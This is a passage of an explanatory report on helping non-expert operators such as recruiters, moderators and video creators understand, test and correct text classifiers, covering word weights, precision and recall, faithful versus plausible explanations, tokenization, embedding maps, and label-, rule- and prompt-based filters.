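# Making text classifiers understandable to the non-experts who run them

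## Who operates a text classifier and what they need to understand

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text one of a fixed set of labels. For example, a spam filter marks each email as spam or not spam. Companies also use classifiers to route customers' questions and sort survey answers. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers are now the first line of moderation on almost all major social media platforms, and that people mostly review edge cases and appeals.

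Text classifiers need maintenance because new topics come up, the meanings of labels shift, and some texts get the wrong label from the start. The person who does this work often knows the subject thoroughly but has never studied machine learning. In the rest of this report, an operator is someone who maintains or supervises a text classifier and has no training in machine learning.

### Three operators

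A recruiter at a large employer may maintain the question bank for a chatbot on the careers page. When a job-seeker types a question, a classifier assigns it to one of the bank's categories, and the chatbot sends the answer the recruiters have stored for that category. *Transparency in Maintenance of Recruitment Chatbots* (Kuksenok and Praß, 2019) describes two companies where two to four recruiters maintained a bank of 100 to 200 categories. When the classifier's confidence was too low, the question went to the recruiters, who could also review and correct answers the chatbot had already sent.

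A professional moderator works faster and has less control. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which software immediately removes posts it flags with high confidence, while trained reviewers judge the other suspected violations and hear appeals. The 25 Snapchat moderators in the study spent about 18 seconds on a post, with individual averages ranging from under 7 seconds to 45. An explanation on a moderator's screen therefore has to be useful within a few seconds.

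The moderator's job is also changing. Citing a Financial Times report, Hutchinson (2026) writes in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI tools already handled half of Meta's content review in June 2026, and that the company wanted to reach 90% by the end of the year. Meta (2026) had announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that experts would "design, train, oversee, and evaluate" the new systems and keep making the riskiest decisions. Fewer people will then judge posts one by one, and more of the remaining work will be supervision.

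The third kind of operator is a video creator who wants to keep comments in order. YouTube offers creators basic or strict filtering and a word filter (*Clicks, comments, consequences*, 2025). On the streaming site Twitch, streamers set a machine-learned filter by category and strength and can add a blocklist (*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, 2025). These settings give creators little room to define their own labels. For *Promptimizer*, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) gave ten YouTube creators a tool for describing their own filters in ordinary language. In three weeks the creators made 41 filters, 23 for unwanted comments and 18 for comments worth finding. One creator, whose channel covers natural disasters, made a filter for conspiracy theories and political agendas. The creators were paid and asked to make at least one new filter a week, which accounts for many of the 41, but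 six of the ten wanted to keep using the tool.

### The other people around a classifier

Developers choose the type of classifier, write the code around it and can inspect every part. In the chatbot projects that Kuksenok and Praß describe, project managers acted as intermediaries between the developers and the recruiters. They ran analysis scripts and suggested what the recruiters should improve. An interface built for operators has to do some of the project managers' work.

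The people whose texts the classifier labels have different needs from its operator. A user whose post was removed wants to know why and have a way to contest the decision, and Meta's support assistant is meant to help with both. The operator also has to consider how the classifier will handle future texts. If a chatbot answers a question about pay with a list of application deadlines, the job-seeker only needs the right answer, but the recruiter needs to know which other questions will get wrong answers for the same reason.

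Researchers began building tools for this kind of work in the early 2000s. In 2004, Godbole, Harpale and colleagues presented a workbench called HIClass in *Document Classification Through Interactive Supervision of Document and Term Labels*. They objected that standard classifiers learned only from labels on whole documents and so made no use of what people know about words. A HIClass user could label single words, or make "blood bank" a separate term from "bank", and then see how each change affected results on test documents.

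The wider approach is called "interactive machine learning", a term Fails and Olsen introduced to research on human-computer interaction in 2003, with a program that let people train an image classifier by painting over the parts it had got wrong. The survey *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) later distinguished the approach by the way the model changes immediately after each piece of input, in one particular respect and by a small amount. Previously, specialists met the subject experts, collected objections, adjusted the model and came back for another meeting. The survey also collected evidence that people tire of answering a program's stream of requests for labels and want to say more than "right" or "wrong".

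Large language models then let people set up a classifier by describing the labels. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 non-programmers build comment filters by labelling examples, writing rules and writing prompts. Prompts generally produced the best filters soonest, but participants found it hard to improve a filter after the first attempt with all three methods.

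### How a text becomes a label

The example from here on is an invented company's recruitment chatbot. It sorts questions under two labels, Salary and Internships, and sends the stored answer for whichever label the classifier picks. *Evaluation and Improvement of Chatbot Text Classification Data Quality* (Kuksenok and Martyniv, 2019) lists both among five topics that made up about a quarter of recent English questions to real recruitment chatbots. A job-seeker asks the company's chatbot, "How much do you pay interns?" The recruiter in charge wants that question under Salary, but the classifier picks Internships, so the chatbot replies with the application dates for internships.

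Suppose the classifier ignores word order and gives each word a number, its weight, which is positive if the word points to Salary and negative if it points to Internships. If "pay" has a weight of 1.4, "much" 0.5, "interns" −2.3 and every other word zero, the sum is −0.4, which is below zero, so the label is Internships. Training means choosing the weights so that, as far as possible, the sums for a collection of labelled questions fall on the correct side of zero. Two common methods, naive Bayes and logistic regression, both add up weights in this way but choose them differently. With more than two labels, each label has its own set of weights. The properties of the text that a classifier uses are called its features, and here they are the words.

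A trained neural network has no such list. It splits the question into words or pieces of words and replaces each with a row of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then combine these rows, so that the numbers for "pay" depend on whether "interns" or "attention" follows. The result is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole question. Texts used in similar ways have similar embeddings. A last step turns the embedding into a score for each label. Training adjusts a very large number of weights, often millions, and none of them corresponds to how much "pay" counts towards Salary.

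A prompted classifier is a large language model given instructions in ordinary language for labelling texts. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the basic method, which is to join an instruction, a policy and the content into one prompt and read off the probability the model gives each label. For moderation, the policy can be long. The prompt in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) has room for a platform's community guidelines, a description of each label and detailed rules, followed by the post and the required answer format. The recruiter's version could be two sentences, one of them stating that Salary includes any question about what interns earn. A prompt with only instructions is called "zero-shot", and one that adds a few labelled examples is called "few-shot".

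The recruiter can change such a classifier by editing a sentence, with no retraining, but the effect of the edit is harder to predict. *Case as Judge* (2026) points out that small changes in a policy's wording or layout can alter decisions about unchanged content. Neumann and colleagues add that the operator's prompt is only one layer of instructions, and that the model developer's instructions take priority over it. Reading the whole prompt therefore doesn't show the recruiter everything that governs the answer.

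### Confidence, precision and recall

Most classifiers give the label they choose a confidence score. For the question about interns' pay, logistic regression would convert the sum of −0.4 into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 0.60, in Internships. HIClass used the gap between the scores of the top two labels. The creators' tool in *Promptimizer* ran its prompt five times, with the comments in a different order each time, and took a majority vote. A three-to-two vote indicates less confidence than a unanimous one.

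Chatbots hand questions over to a person based on the classifier's confidence. If the recruiter's chatbot handed over every question below 0.70, a person would have answered the one about interns. But when a classifier's confidence is 0.60, it may be right far more or far less often than six times in ten, and the only way to find out is to compare its labels with correct ones.

Say the recruiter reads 200 past questions and notes the label that each should have had.

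| Right label | Classifier chose Salary | Classifier chose Internships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Internships | 5 | 135 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The classifier labeled 50 questions Salary, 45 of them correctly, so its precision for Salary is 45/50, or 0.90. There were 60 real Salary questions, of which it found 45, so its recall is 45/60, or 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.90 × 0.75 / (0.90 + 0.75), or 0.82. Over both labels, the classifier was right 180 times out of 200, or 90%, but one in four people who asked about salary got an answer about internships.

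Which of the two figures matters more depends on the operator. Low precision in a comment filter means that harmless comments disappear, and low recall means that abuse gets through. Creators in 

*Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a paper on hateful comments about disability, describes problems people had with word filters. One person found that a preset filter on Twitch removed words he did not consider offensive. Another entered keywords from a comment that a pornographic account kept posting, but the filter did not stop the comments.

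Averages can also hide where mistakes fall. In November 2026, Meta said its newer systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers, while employees told the Guardian that the systems often removed posts wrongly and had particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both claims. Both can be true, because a system can improve overall while getting worse for speakers of one language. The employees are anonymous and the 13% comes from Meta's own tests, so neither claim is enough to establish how well the systems work.

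### The operator's tasks

The recruiter's work on the chatbot falls into six tasks, each with a question that the interface should help to answer.

| Task | The recruiter's question |
|---|---|
| Teach | How do I get across what belongs under Salary? |
| Read a decision | Why did this question go to Internships? |
| Find errors | Which other questions go wrong in the same way? |
| Correct | What should I change, and by how much? |
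| Test | Did the change help, and did it break anything? |
| Keep running | Do the labels still fit what people ask? |

Testing is easy to skip because a correction often appears to work. Suppose the recruiter changes the weight of "interns" from −2.3 to −1.3. The sum for "How much do you pay interns?" rises to 0.6, and the question moves to Salary as intended. But "Do interns pay for their own travel?", which belongs under Internships, rises from −0.9 to 0.1 and moves to Salary too. The recruiter won't see this error unless the interface runs other questions through the changed classifier. *Automatic, Real-time Classification of User Feedback Using Large Language Models* (2026) says that going beyond such spot checks takes some knowledge of machine learning, and calls for tools that show non-technical users how their classifiers perform on test data.

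### Explanations that are true and explanations that sound right

A model is interpretable if a person can follow how it gets from the text to the label. An interface is understandable if the operator who uses it comes away with correct beliefs about what the classifier does. Either is possible without the other. Word weights are interpretable, but there may be thousands of them. Amershi and colleagues recount a study in which people could request an explanation of why a text classifier had assigned one label rather than another, and then adjust the weights. Most participants made their classifiers significantly more accurate, but they struggled to identify which words to adjust. Even a model that simply adds up weights can be unreadable if its features are not words. The chatbots Kuksenok and Martyniv describe applied logistic regression to embeddings, so each weight belonged to a position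 in a list of numbers.

A faithful explanation matches what actually caused the classifier's decision, while a plausible one seems reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In HIClass, the weights for a news category about crude oil showed that the classifier treated the name "Reagan" as evidence for that category. That is not a plausible reason to file an article under oil, but it was faithful, and it showed the user a fault to fix, which a more plausible explanation would have hidden.

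Prompted classifiers carry the opposite risk. Their explanations nearly always read well, so operators may trust them even when the model does not follow them. Creators in the *Promptimizer* study rated their filters as easy to interpret, and one recalled reading the filter descriptions and thinking, "Oh, that's how they caught this comment." Those ratings measure how clear the descriptions seemed to the creators, not whether the model applied them as written.

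A wrong explanation can also change a person's judgement. Calabrese and colleagues cite an experiment in which incorrect explanations persuaded crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful, though they caution that non-professionals often change their minds about such posts anyway.

An operator can judge an explanation's plausibility by reading it, but has to run an experiment to test its faithfulness. If the chatbot's explanation is that "interns" decided the label, the recruiter can replace that word with "analysts", which has no weight. With the original weights, this raises the sum from −0.4 to 1.9 and changes the label to Salary, as expected if the explanation is faithful.

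## Why text is hard to show and explain

The recruiter could test an explanation by swapping "interns" for "analysts" because the invented classifier scores whole words one at a time and the new question was still one somebody might ask. Real classifiers and messages often don't meet these conditions. Some of the difficulties below also arise with images or tables, but language makes most of them worse.

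### Text has to be read

A person can look over a thousand small photographs and notice within seconds that several are upside down, but reading a thousand 15-word questions takes about an hour at 240 words a minute.

An interface for images can rely on quick comparison. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025), 98 people judged whether a classifier had correctly identified handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script unfamiliar to them. Beside each of 36 digits, they saw three training images with the label the classifier had chosen. One group saw the images most similar to the new digit, and the other saw images typical of the label. The second group was more accurate (70% against 65%) and faster (12.9 seconds per digit against 15.7). The two groups trusted the system about equally.

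Ford and Keane studied images, and their method does not carry over easily to text. To find typical digits, they took the median of each pixel across all the training images for a label, which gave them one representative image. There is no comparable way to take the median of a thousand questions and get a typical question. An interface can still pick out three typical Salary questions, but the recruiter has to read them, and a moderator who spends 18 seconds on a post has little time to read three more.

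*Why More Text is (Often) Better* (2022) compared charts with a written account of the same data. More participants called the text slow and difficult than said the same of any chart. Even so, 25 participants preferred the text, and one praised the nuance and detail that language allows.

### Meaning in combinations

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a film-review classifier gives it a score of +2, where scores above zero count as positive. Removing "never" lowers the score to −2, and removing "fails" lowers it to −1. By this measure, both words push the classifier towards the positive label, and Kang and colleagues report that standard methods of scoring single words mark both as positive. An operator who sees "fails" highlighted as positive may expect the classifier to treat it as praise everywhere, including in "The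 ending fails".

Scoring groups of words would show that the two belong together, but a 100-word review contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Kang and colleagues assumed that only a few groups have much effect, which let them handle inputs of about 1,000 words. Earlier methods for scoring groups had handled only about 20. The interface then has to show that two words act together even when they are far apart, which is harder than colouring each word. Methods that score single words still miss phrases when applied to large language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows some of these methods selecting isolated words such as "positive" in an example that the model had labelled negative.

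Sometimes the model itself mishandles the combination. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37 to 71% of the answers that were correct for the ordinary question stayed the same when the question was negated. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that models do react to a negation internally, but often give the same answer anyway. These experiments did not test classifiers, but a recruiter who adds "Do not put questions about interns' pay under Internships" to a prompt has good reason to test that sentence. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found very different accuracy when the same negation was written as a prefix and as the word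 "not". A model may therefore treat "unpaid" and "not paid" differently, even if the recruiter reads them as the same.

Word order causes a similar problem. "Can I move from an internship to a job?" and "Can I move from a job to an internship?" contain the same words, so a classifier that adds up word weights must give them the same label. Neural networks can use word order but often don't. According to *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024), language models tend to accept scrambled text when the order adds little and can be recovered from the words. *Out of Order* (2020) points out that people sometimes do the same, especially when only one reading is plausible.

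The evidence that a comment is sarcastic may lie outside its text. "Wow, what generous pay" is a compliment or a complaint depending on the pay. Speech provides more clues than text. In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* (2025), sound was the most useful single source of information in both English and Chinese recordings. Large language models are now the best detectors of sarcasm, but *RAM-SD* (2026) notes that they are still sensitive to the wording of the prompt and have trouble with cultural nuance. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) concludes that making models larger does not by itself solve these problems. A comment filter should therefore show its operator the video's title and the earlier comments, because highlighting words in the comment may explain nothing.

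### Words cut into fragments

Language models split text into pieces called tokens, which may mean nothing to a reader. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), a paper on a software library for explaining models, gives the example of "spending", which a model can split into "sp" and "ending". If a job-seeker asks "Do interns get spending money?" and the screen highlights "ending", the recruiter may think the classifier classified it as a question about when the internship ends.

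The interface can avoid this by giving each word a single score, but there are several ways to calculate one. *DePass* (2025) allows the scores of a word's fragments to be added up, while *Learning to Explain* (2026) takes the highest. Suppose "spending" is split into "sp", which scores 0.3, and "ending", which scores 0.4, while "interns" scores 0.5. Adding gives "spending" 0.7 and makes it the most important word. Taking the highest gives it 0.4 and puts "interns" first. The recruiter would see a different explanation of the same decision depending on the method.

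A single score for a whole word can also hide a fault. For example, "painless" ends in a negative suffix but is usually praise. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) found that models too often classified words with negative prefixes or suffixes as negative, and that the error could be traced to the prefix or suffix by scoring each fragment of the word. An interface could show whole-word scores first and let the operator see the fragment scores when a word's score looks odd.

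### Sentences nobody would write

The usual way to find out whether a word mattered is to delete it and run the classifier again. With the recruiter's word weights, deleting a word removes one number from the sum and changes nothing else. But a neural network has to process the remaining text, and deleting "pay" from "How much do you pay interns?" leaves "How much do you interns?", which is unlike anything in the training data.

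Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found that neural networks could behave very strangely on texts with words removed. They kept deleting the least important word for as long as the network's answer stayed the same. One network answered questions about a paragraph on the inventor Nikola Tesla. When they cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", the network still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Another network judged whether a second sentence followed from a first, contradicted it or did neither, and the second sentence shrank to 1.5 words on average. People did worse with the shortened texts on every task, and had almost no preference between them and texts that the researchers had cut at random.

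The scores for individual words were unstable too. In one question, deleting one other word moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least. Feng and colleagues attributed this behaviour to overconfidence on inputs unlike the training data, and trained the networks further to be unsure about the shortened texts. Accuracy on normal texts hardly changed. The improvement was modest on the sentence pairs, where the average number of words left rose from 1.5 to 2.2.

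In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that a fall in confidence after a deletion is a real fact about the network, but argue that it may not reflect what the network learned from its data, which is what people expect of an explanation. If the network never saw a blank in training, its response to one depends partly on the random numbers it started with. It also depends on how the words are removed. With the same words missing, accuracy differed by up to ten points between using a placeholder and using a row of zeros. As a remedy, they trained the network on texts with most of the words removed, alongside the complete ones. This lowered accuracy on normal texts by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

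Operators can rarely retrain a network, so a correction that leaves the network unchanged is more practical. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that blanks can push a model towards one label even when the evidence for another is still there. To counteract this, they fitted a small adjustment to the model's output scores. It reduced the bias in a language model answering medical questions, but they used brain scans rather than text to test whether explanations improved. The adjustment needs the model's scores for the possible labels, which some online language models do not supply.

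For an operator, it is often better to replace a word than to delete it, and to show the altered sentence next to the new result. The recruiter can then see whether the altered sentence is a sensible test. Sometimes a whole phrase has to be replaced. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* points out that changing only "Palm" in the name of a Florida city can produce a city that does not exist.

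### Embeddings without names

A table of job applicants might have a column named "years of experience", which a chart can use as an axis. The numbers in an embedding have no such names, so designers often flatten embeddings into a map, where each text is a dot and similar texts should lie close together. *Visualizing Spatial Semantics of Dimensionally Reduced Text Embeddings* (2024) reports that users of such maps struggle to work out why a document is where it is, or what the documents in a group have in common.

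The distances can mislead as well. A popular flattening method called t-SNE is designed to keep each text near its closest neighbours. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that the method can draw clearly separate groups from data that has almost none, because adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. Suppose the squared distance is 1 between two questions on the same topic and 4 between questions on different topics. Adding 100 makes these 101 and 104, so the topics are barely separate, but t-SNE draws the same picture.

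t-SNE also cannot place one text far from all the others. In Bergam and colleagues' experiments, remote points often ended up inside a group, so a recruiter could easily miss a question that belongs to no category. Switching to another method does not remove the problem, since any flattening to a few dimensions misrepresents neighbourhoods for almost all data, according to a 2026 proof they cite. Earlier proofs do show that t-SNE preserves compact, well-separated groups, so a map can still suggest which questions to read together.

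*A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpreted distances between groups on such maps, even though the method had not preserved those distances. The layout also depends on the texts, the settings and a random starting point. Atzberger, Cech and colleagues (2024) set out to measure these three influences in *A Large-Scale Sensitivity Analysis on Latent Embeddings and Dimensionality Reductions*. After an update, the Salary questions may appear in a different corner of the map even if the questions have not changed.

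### Questions that do not fit the labels

"What's the going rate for summer students?" is about interns' pay but contains neither "interns" nor "pay". Every word in it has a weight of zero, so the recruiter's classifier has no evidence for classifying it. For *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019), paid volunteers wrote requests to an imaginary assistant with 150 categories. One of the requests to update a to-do list was "nuke all items on my todo list". A recruiter could not list every such wording in advance.

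People also ask for things that no category covers. Larson and colleagues consider this inevitable, since most users do not know exactly what a chatbot can do. A classifier that must choose from a fixed set of labels may assign one to such a question with high confidence. "My son interns for you, can I visit him?" contains "interns", so the recruiter's classifier puts it under Internships with a confidence of 0.91.

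*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compares three kinds of classifier on Larson and colleagues' requests. The prompted classifier was Claude Haiku 4.5, which received the list of categories but no examples.

| Classifier | Accuracy on requests that fit a category | Share of other requests it caught |
|---|---|---|
| Word weights | 90.7% | 36.4% |
| Trained neural network | 96.0% | 58.1% |
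| Prompted classifier | 89.2% | 85.6% |

The prompted classifier was much better at recognising requests that fit no category, but slightly worse than the other classifiers on ordinary requests. Rodrigues and Vas tested only one small language model, so larger models may well do better on both. Whichever classifier the recruiter uses, the interface needs a place to collect requests that fit no category, because they show which categories are missing.

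Other questions fit two categories. One recruiter might put "Do interns get travel money?" under Salary, and another might put it under Internships. The sentence pairs in Feng and colleagues' study give a rough idea of how common such differences can be. Crowd workers who saw the full sentences chose the reference label for about 76% of the pairs where the second sentence followed from the first or contradicted it, but for only 55% of the pairs where it did neither. Some of the mismatches may be due to carelessness, but disagreement over labels also came up in Wang and colleagues' comment-filter experiment.

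When people disagree about the correct labels, a classifier's accuracy depends on whose labels it is measured against. The recruiter found 20 mistakes among 200 past questions, which makes the classifier 90% accurate. If a colleague would have accepted the classifier's label for 12 of those 20 and agreed with the recruiter about everything else, it would be 96% accurate by the colleague's standard. Explaining the classifier's decisions cannot settle which of the two people is right. An interface can help by letting both record their labels and listing the questions they label differently, so that they can agree on a clearer definition of Salary.

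### Differences between languages

German speakers can ask about internship pay in one word, "Praktikumsvergütung". A classifier may have learned weights for "Praktikum" and "Vergütung" but none for the compound. In Turkish, "gelmedi" means "did not come", and the middle syllable, "me", means "not". *Optimal Turkish Subword Strategies at Scale* (2026) tested models that split Turkish words into meaningful parts like this, and found that the parts expressing negation strongly influenced decisions. Highlighting the whole word would not show the operator that the negation was responsible.

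Most models do not split words so neatly. *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation in the Turkic Language Family* (2026) explains that developers usually derive the splitting rules from text mostly in Indo-European languages, which can break a long Turkic word into many pieces that cut across its meaningful parts. The causes differ by language. *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a system that used about 4.4 pieces per Nepali word because a common splitting rule did not count vowel signs as letters and cut the word at every one. Adding more Nepali text made no difference. For Tamil, *VerChol* (2026) reduced the number of pieces per word from 3.52 to 1.86 by following the grammar.

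Words in Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken in Russia, are split into extra pieces for a different reason. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) compares Bashkir with Turkish, which also builds words from many parts, and attributes the extra pieces to a shortage of text rather than to Bashkir's grammar or script. The number of pieces per word also correlated with how well the models performed in Bashkir. An operator who handles several languages may therefore need a different display for each, with whole words highlighted in English and parts of words in Turkish, and should expect more wrong labels in languages where the available models are weak.

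## Choosing how the operator teaches the classifier

Before the chatbot can sort questions, the recruiter has to teach it which ones belong under Salary. The recruiter can label past questions, write rules about words, or write instructions for a language model. The choice affects how soon the classifier becomes useful and what the recruiter can look at when it makes a mistake.

### What the operator can inspect later

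If the recruiter labels past questions, she or he can reread the labels later and change any that look wrong, but the labels don't show what the classifier learned from them. Unless the classifier has word weights to read, any explanation of its decisions has to be an estimate.

A rule might put every question containing "pay", "salary" or "wage" under Salary. The recruiter can read the whole rule, and the explanation of a decision is always faithful because the matching word caused it. But the rule also mislabels "Do interns pay for their own travel?" as Salary. An exception for "pay for" fixes that but wrongly excludes "Do you pay for overtime?". A rule determines the label by itself, unlike the word weights that people can adjust in tools such as the research prototype EluciDebug.

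Instructions are just as easy to read and edit, but the recruiter can't see how the model interprets them. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* gave two models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, the same moderation policy from the social network Bluesky. Qwen often labelled posts safe that Gemma labelled rude. Two of the researchers separately reviewed the models' disagreements and often differed about which model had made the better decision.

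### Three methods, the same 37 people

The comment-filter experiment by Wang and colleagues compared the three methods directly. Its participants, mostly undergraduates, imagined being YouTube creators whose videos on gun control had gone viral. Each first labelled 100 real comments "keep" or "remove". These labelled comments became a personal test set, so the experiment measured how well each filter matched its builder's wishes. A shared standard would have made little sense, since for half of the comments the majority view had at most 75% support.

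Participants then had 15 minutes with each of three programs, in random order, not counting time spent waiting for the computer.

- **Labels.** The program turned comments into embeddings and trained a naive Bayes classifier on the participant's labels. It used "active learning", which means that the program chooses what the person labels next. Here it chose the comments with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
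- **Rules.** Participants listed phrases, and the program removed comments that contained one of them. A rule could also require a phrase from each of two lists, or make an exception for a third. A language model suggested similar phrases, and the program could catch variants such as "coooool".
- **Prompts.** Participants described unwanted comments in ordinary language, with examples if they liked, and GPT-4 applied the descriptions. The program ran each description separately so that it could show which one had removed a comment. It did not ask GPT-4 for reasons, because earlier studies had found that such reasons can be inaccurate.

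After 15 minutes, prompts had an F1 score 0.141 higher than labels and 0.105 higher than rules.

| Minutes | F1: prompts over labels | F1: prompts over rules | Recall: prompts over labels | Recall: prompts over rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.159 | +0.155 | +0.190 | +0.277 |
| 10 | +0.159 | +0.133 | +0.227 | +0.270 |
| 15 | +0.141 | +0.105 | +0.205 | +0.232 |

Prompts led mostly because of their higher recall. Participants wanted to remove an average of 35 of their 100 comments, so a recall advantage of 0.232 means prompts caught about eight more of these than rules did. Yet the two methods had almost identical accuracy, which implies prompts also removed roughly eight more comments that participants wanted to keep. One participant thought losing a harmless comment mattered far less than seeing an unwanted one, while another wanted to keep even outlandish opinions to avoid ending up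 in an echo chamber.

Prompts reached 95% of their peak F1 within about five minutes on average. Participants then edited them less and less, and the scores levelled off. The rules' recall kept rising for the full 15 minutes, narrowing the gap with the prompts, and a longer session might have narrowed it further.

Precision stalled in all three systems. With labels, it started very low and rose for about five minutes, but finished 0.097 below rules. With rules, it fell at first and then stayed flat. With prompts, it hardly changed after the first two minutes. Participants tended to add new kinds of unwanted comment instead of narrowing their existing rules and prompts, and many found narrowing harder.

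The GPT-4 version dates from late 2023, so current models would probably do better with the same prompts. But no model can apply a person's own distinction between a joke and an insult until the person explains it, and many participants struggled to explain it.

### Which preferences suited which method

Labelling suited people who recognised an unwanted comment when they saw one but could not say what made it unwanted. They rated it less demanding and less frustrating than the other methods. People who already knew what they wanted found it a roundabout way to say so. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but could not find enough of them to label. Another wondered what would happen if all the unwanted comments mentioned Texas. The classifier might learn to remove comments about Texas, and the operator could not tell this from the list of labels.

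Prompts suited preferences that were clear and general, such as removing hate speech. One participant said a rule might need a list of 1,000 words, whereas ten were enough to convey the idea in a prompt to a language model. Prompts could also express how two things were related. A participant who wanted to remove attacks on organisations made one list of attacking phrases and another of organisations, but a rule requiring a phrase from each did not capture what they meant. Prompts worked badly when the decision depended on something outside the comment. GPT-4 had no access to the videos, so it could not identify off-topic comments, and one participant could not get it to recognise false claims about Portland.

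Rules suited specific topics and events. Someone upset by news of a bombing could block a few words connected with it without filtering out other subjects. When participants ranked the three methods for use in real life, no method was a clear favourite, even though prompts scored better.

### Understanding a mistake and fixing it

Participants understood their filters' mistakes best when they had built the filters by writing rules. They could see when they had forgotten a spelling and add it. They could also see when a word had both harmless and harmful uses, but there was often no good way to fix that.

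Participants understood the mistakes of prompt-based filters slightly better than those of label-based ones, because they could reread the prompt but had no way to trace a mistake to the labels that had caused it. Sometimes rereading the prompt didn't help. One filter removed the comment "Jessica is the best", and its owner, who had asked for the removal of harmful descriptions, could only guess why. Another participant pasted an unwanted comment into the prompt as an example, and the filter still let it through. Others could not get GPT-4 to separate mild insults from serious ones, or threats from ordinary uses of "shoot" and "kill".

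Several people dealt with these problems by borrowing from the other methods. Some wrote rules as prompts, listing insults to remove. Others added misclassified comments to the prompt as examples, and four people included more than five examples. One of the four noticed that the model seemed to make mistakes when many of the examples were very similar.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* found a similar effect on Bluesky posts, which included images as well as text. Its prompts contained ten past decisions for each label. Most models did best when these were typical posts for the label, and the models flagged too many posts when the examples were the ones most similar to the post under review. With typical examples, the best model reached an F1 of 0.59, against 0.60 with written instructions. This difference is negligible because only about 27 of the 1,000 randomly chosen posts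 in that test were harmful, but using the examples cost 2.7 times as much.

The same experiments suggest that detailed rules can improve precision. When the researchers added rules about what each label covered, along with exceptions, the models flagged about half as many posts and F1 rose by up to 25%. These rules ran to about 1,200 words, far more than most people would write in 15 minutes. Operators who would rather not start by writing could use Wang and colleagues' Promptimizer, which turns a person's labels into a readable first prompt.

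### Finding examples worth labelling

One problem with labelling in the 37-person experiment was that the program chose the comments, so the person looking for calls for violence could not search for them. In *Rapidly scaling dialog systems with interactive learning* (2015), Williams, Niraula and colleagues describe a tool that lets people search for examples to label. They worked on Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, which used a separate classifier to recognise each intent, or kind of thing a user might want. Adding an intent had previously taken about half a dozen specialists several weeks.

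With the new tool, one person starts by searching past requests for likely words and labelling the results. After each label, the tool retrains the classifier, which then suggests labels for the next search results. The person can also ask for requests with a particular score. The classifier is least sure about those near 0.5, and those with very high or low scores may include confident mistakes. A panel lists the words and phrases the classifier uses as features, and the person can add or remove some and see the effect within seconds. This kind of labelling therefore leaves a list of features to inspect as well as the labels.

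Labeling speeds up as the classifier improves. For an intent covering questions about a film's length, the first 100 labels took 28 minutes and the last 100 of 600 took nine. The finished classifier had a precision of 81%. It wrongly accepted "How long is Burger King open", for example, because "Burger" and "King" are both film titles.

A designer who was not a machine-learning expert then used the tool to make Cortana recognise compliments. This took 135 minutes and 2,254 labels, or one label every 3.6 seconds. In a sample of 144,000 live requests, the classifier classified 1,160 as compliments. Its precision was between 97.7% and 99.9%, depending on how one counts phrases such as "that's great", which are compliments only in some contexts.

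Williams and colleagues could not measure recall because compliments were too rare, with only one or two in 512 randomly chosen requests. This rarity also made search very important. If the designer had labelled 2,254 requests at random, only about 11 would have been compliments, too few to train a useful classifier. About half of the requests the designer actually labelled were compliments.

Operators may also change their minds about the labels as they work. Someone building a calendar intent might begin by grouping "Show me my calendar" with "Am I free at 3 PM?" and later decide that the two requests need different answers. The tool lets people revise the definition and the earlier labels as they go. Under the old process, people often discovered such problems only when specialists measured the finished classifier, and everyone had to start again.

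The Cortana designer labelled far more texts than the participants in the 37-person experiment, who read 133 comments on average when labelling. This may be one reason labelling did poorly in the experiment. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reviews research showing that trained neural networks tend to classify text better than prompted models when they have enough labelled data, but give unstable results with only a few examples.

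### Writing examples from scratch

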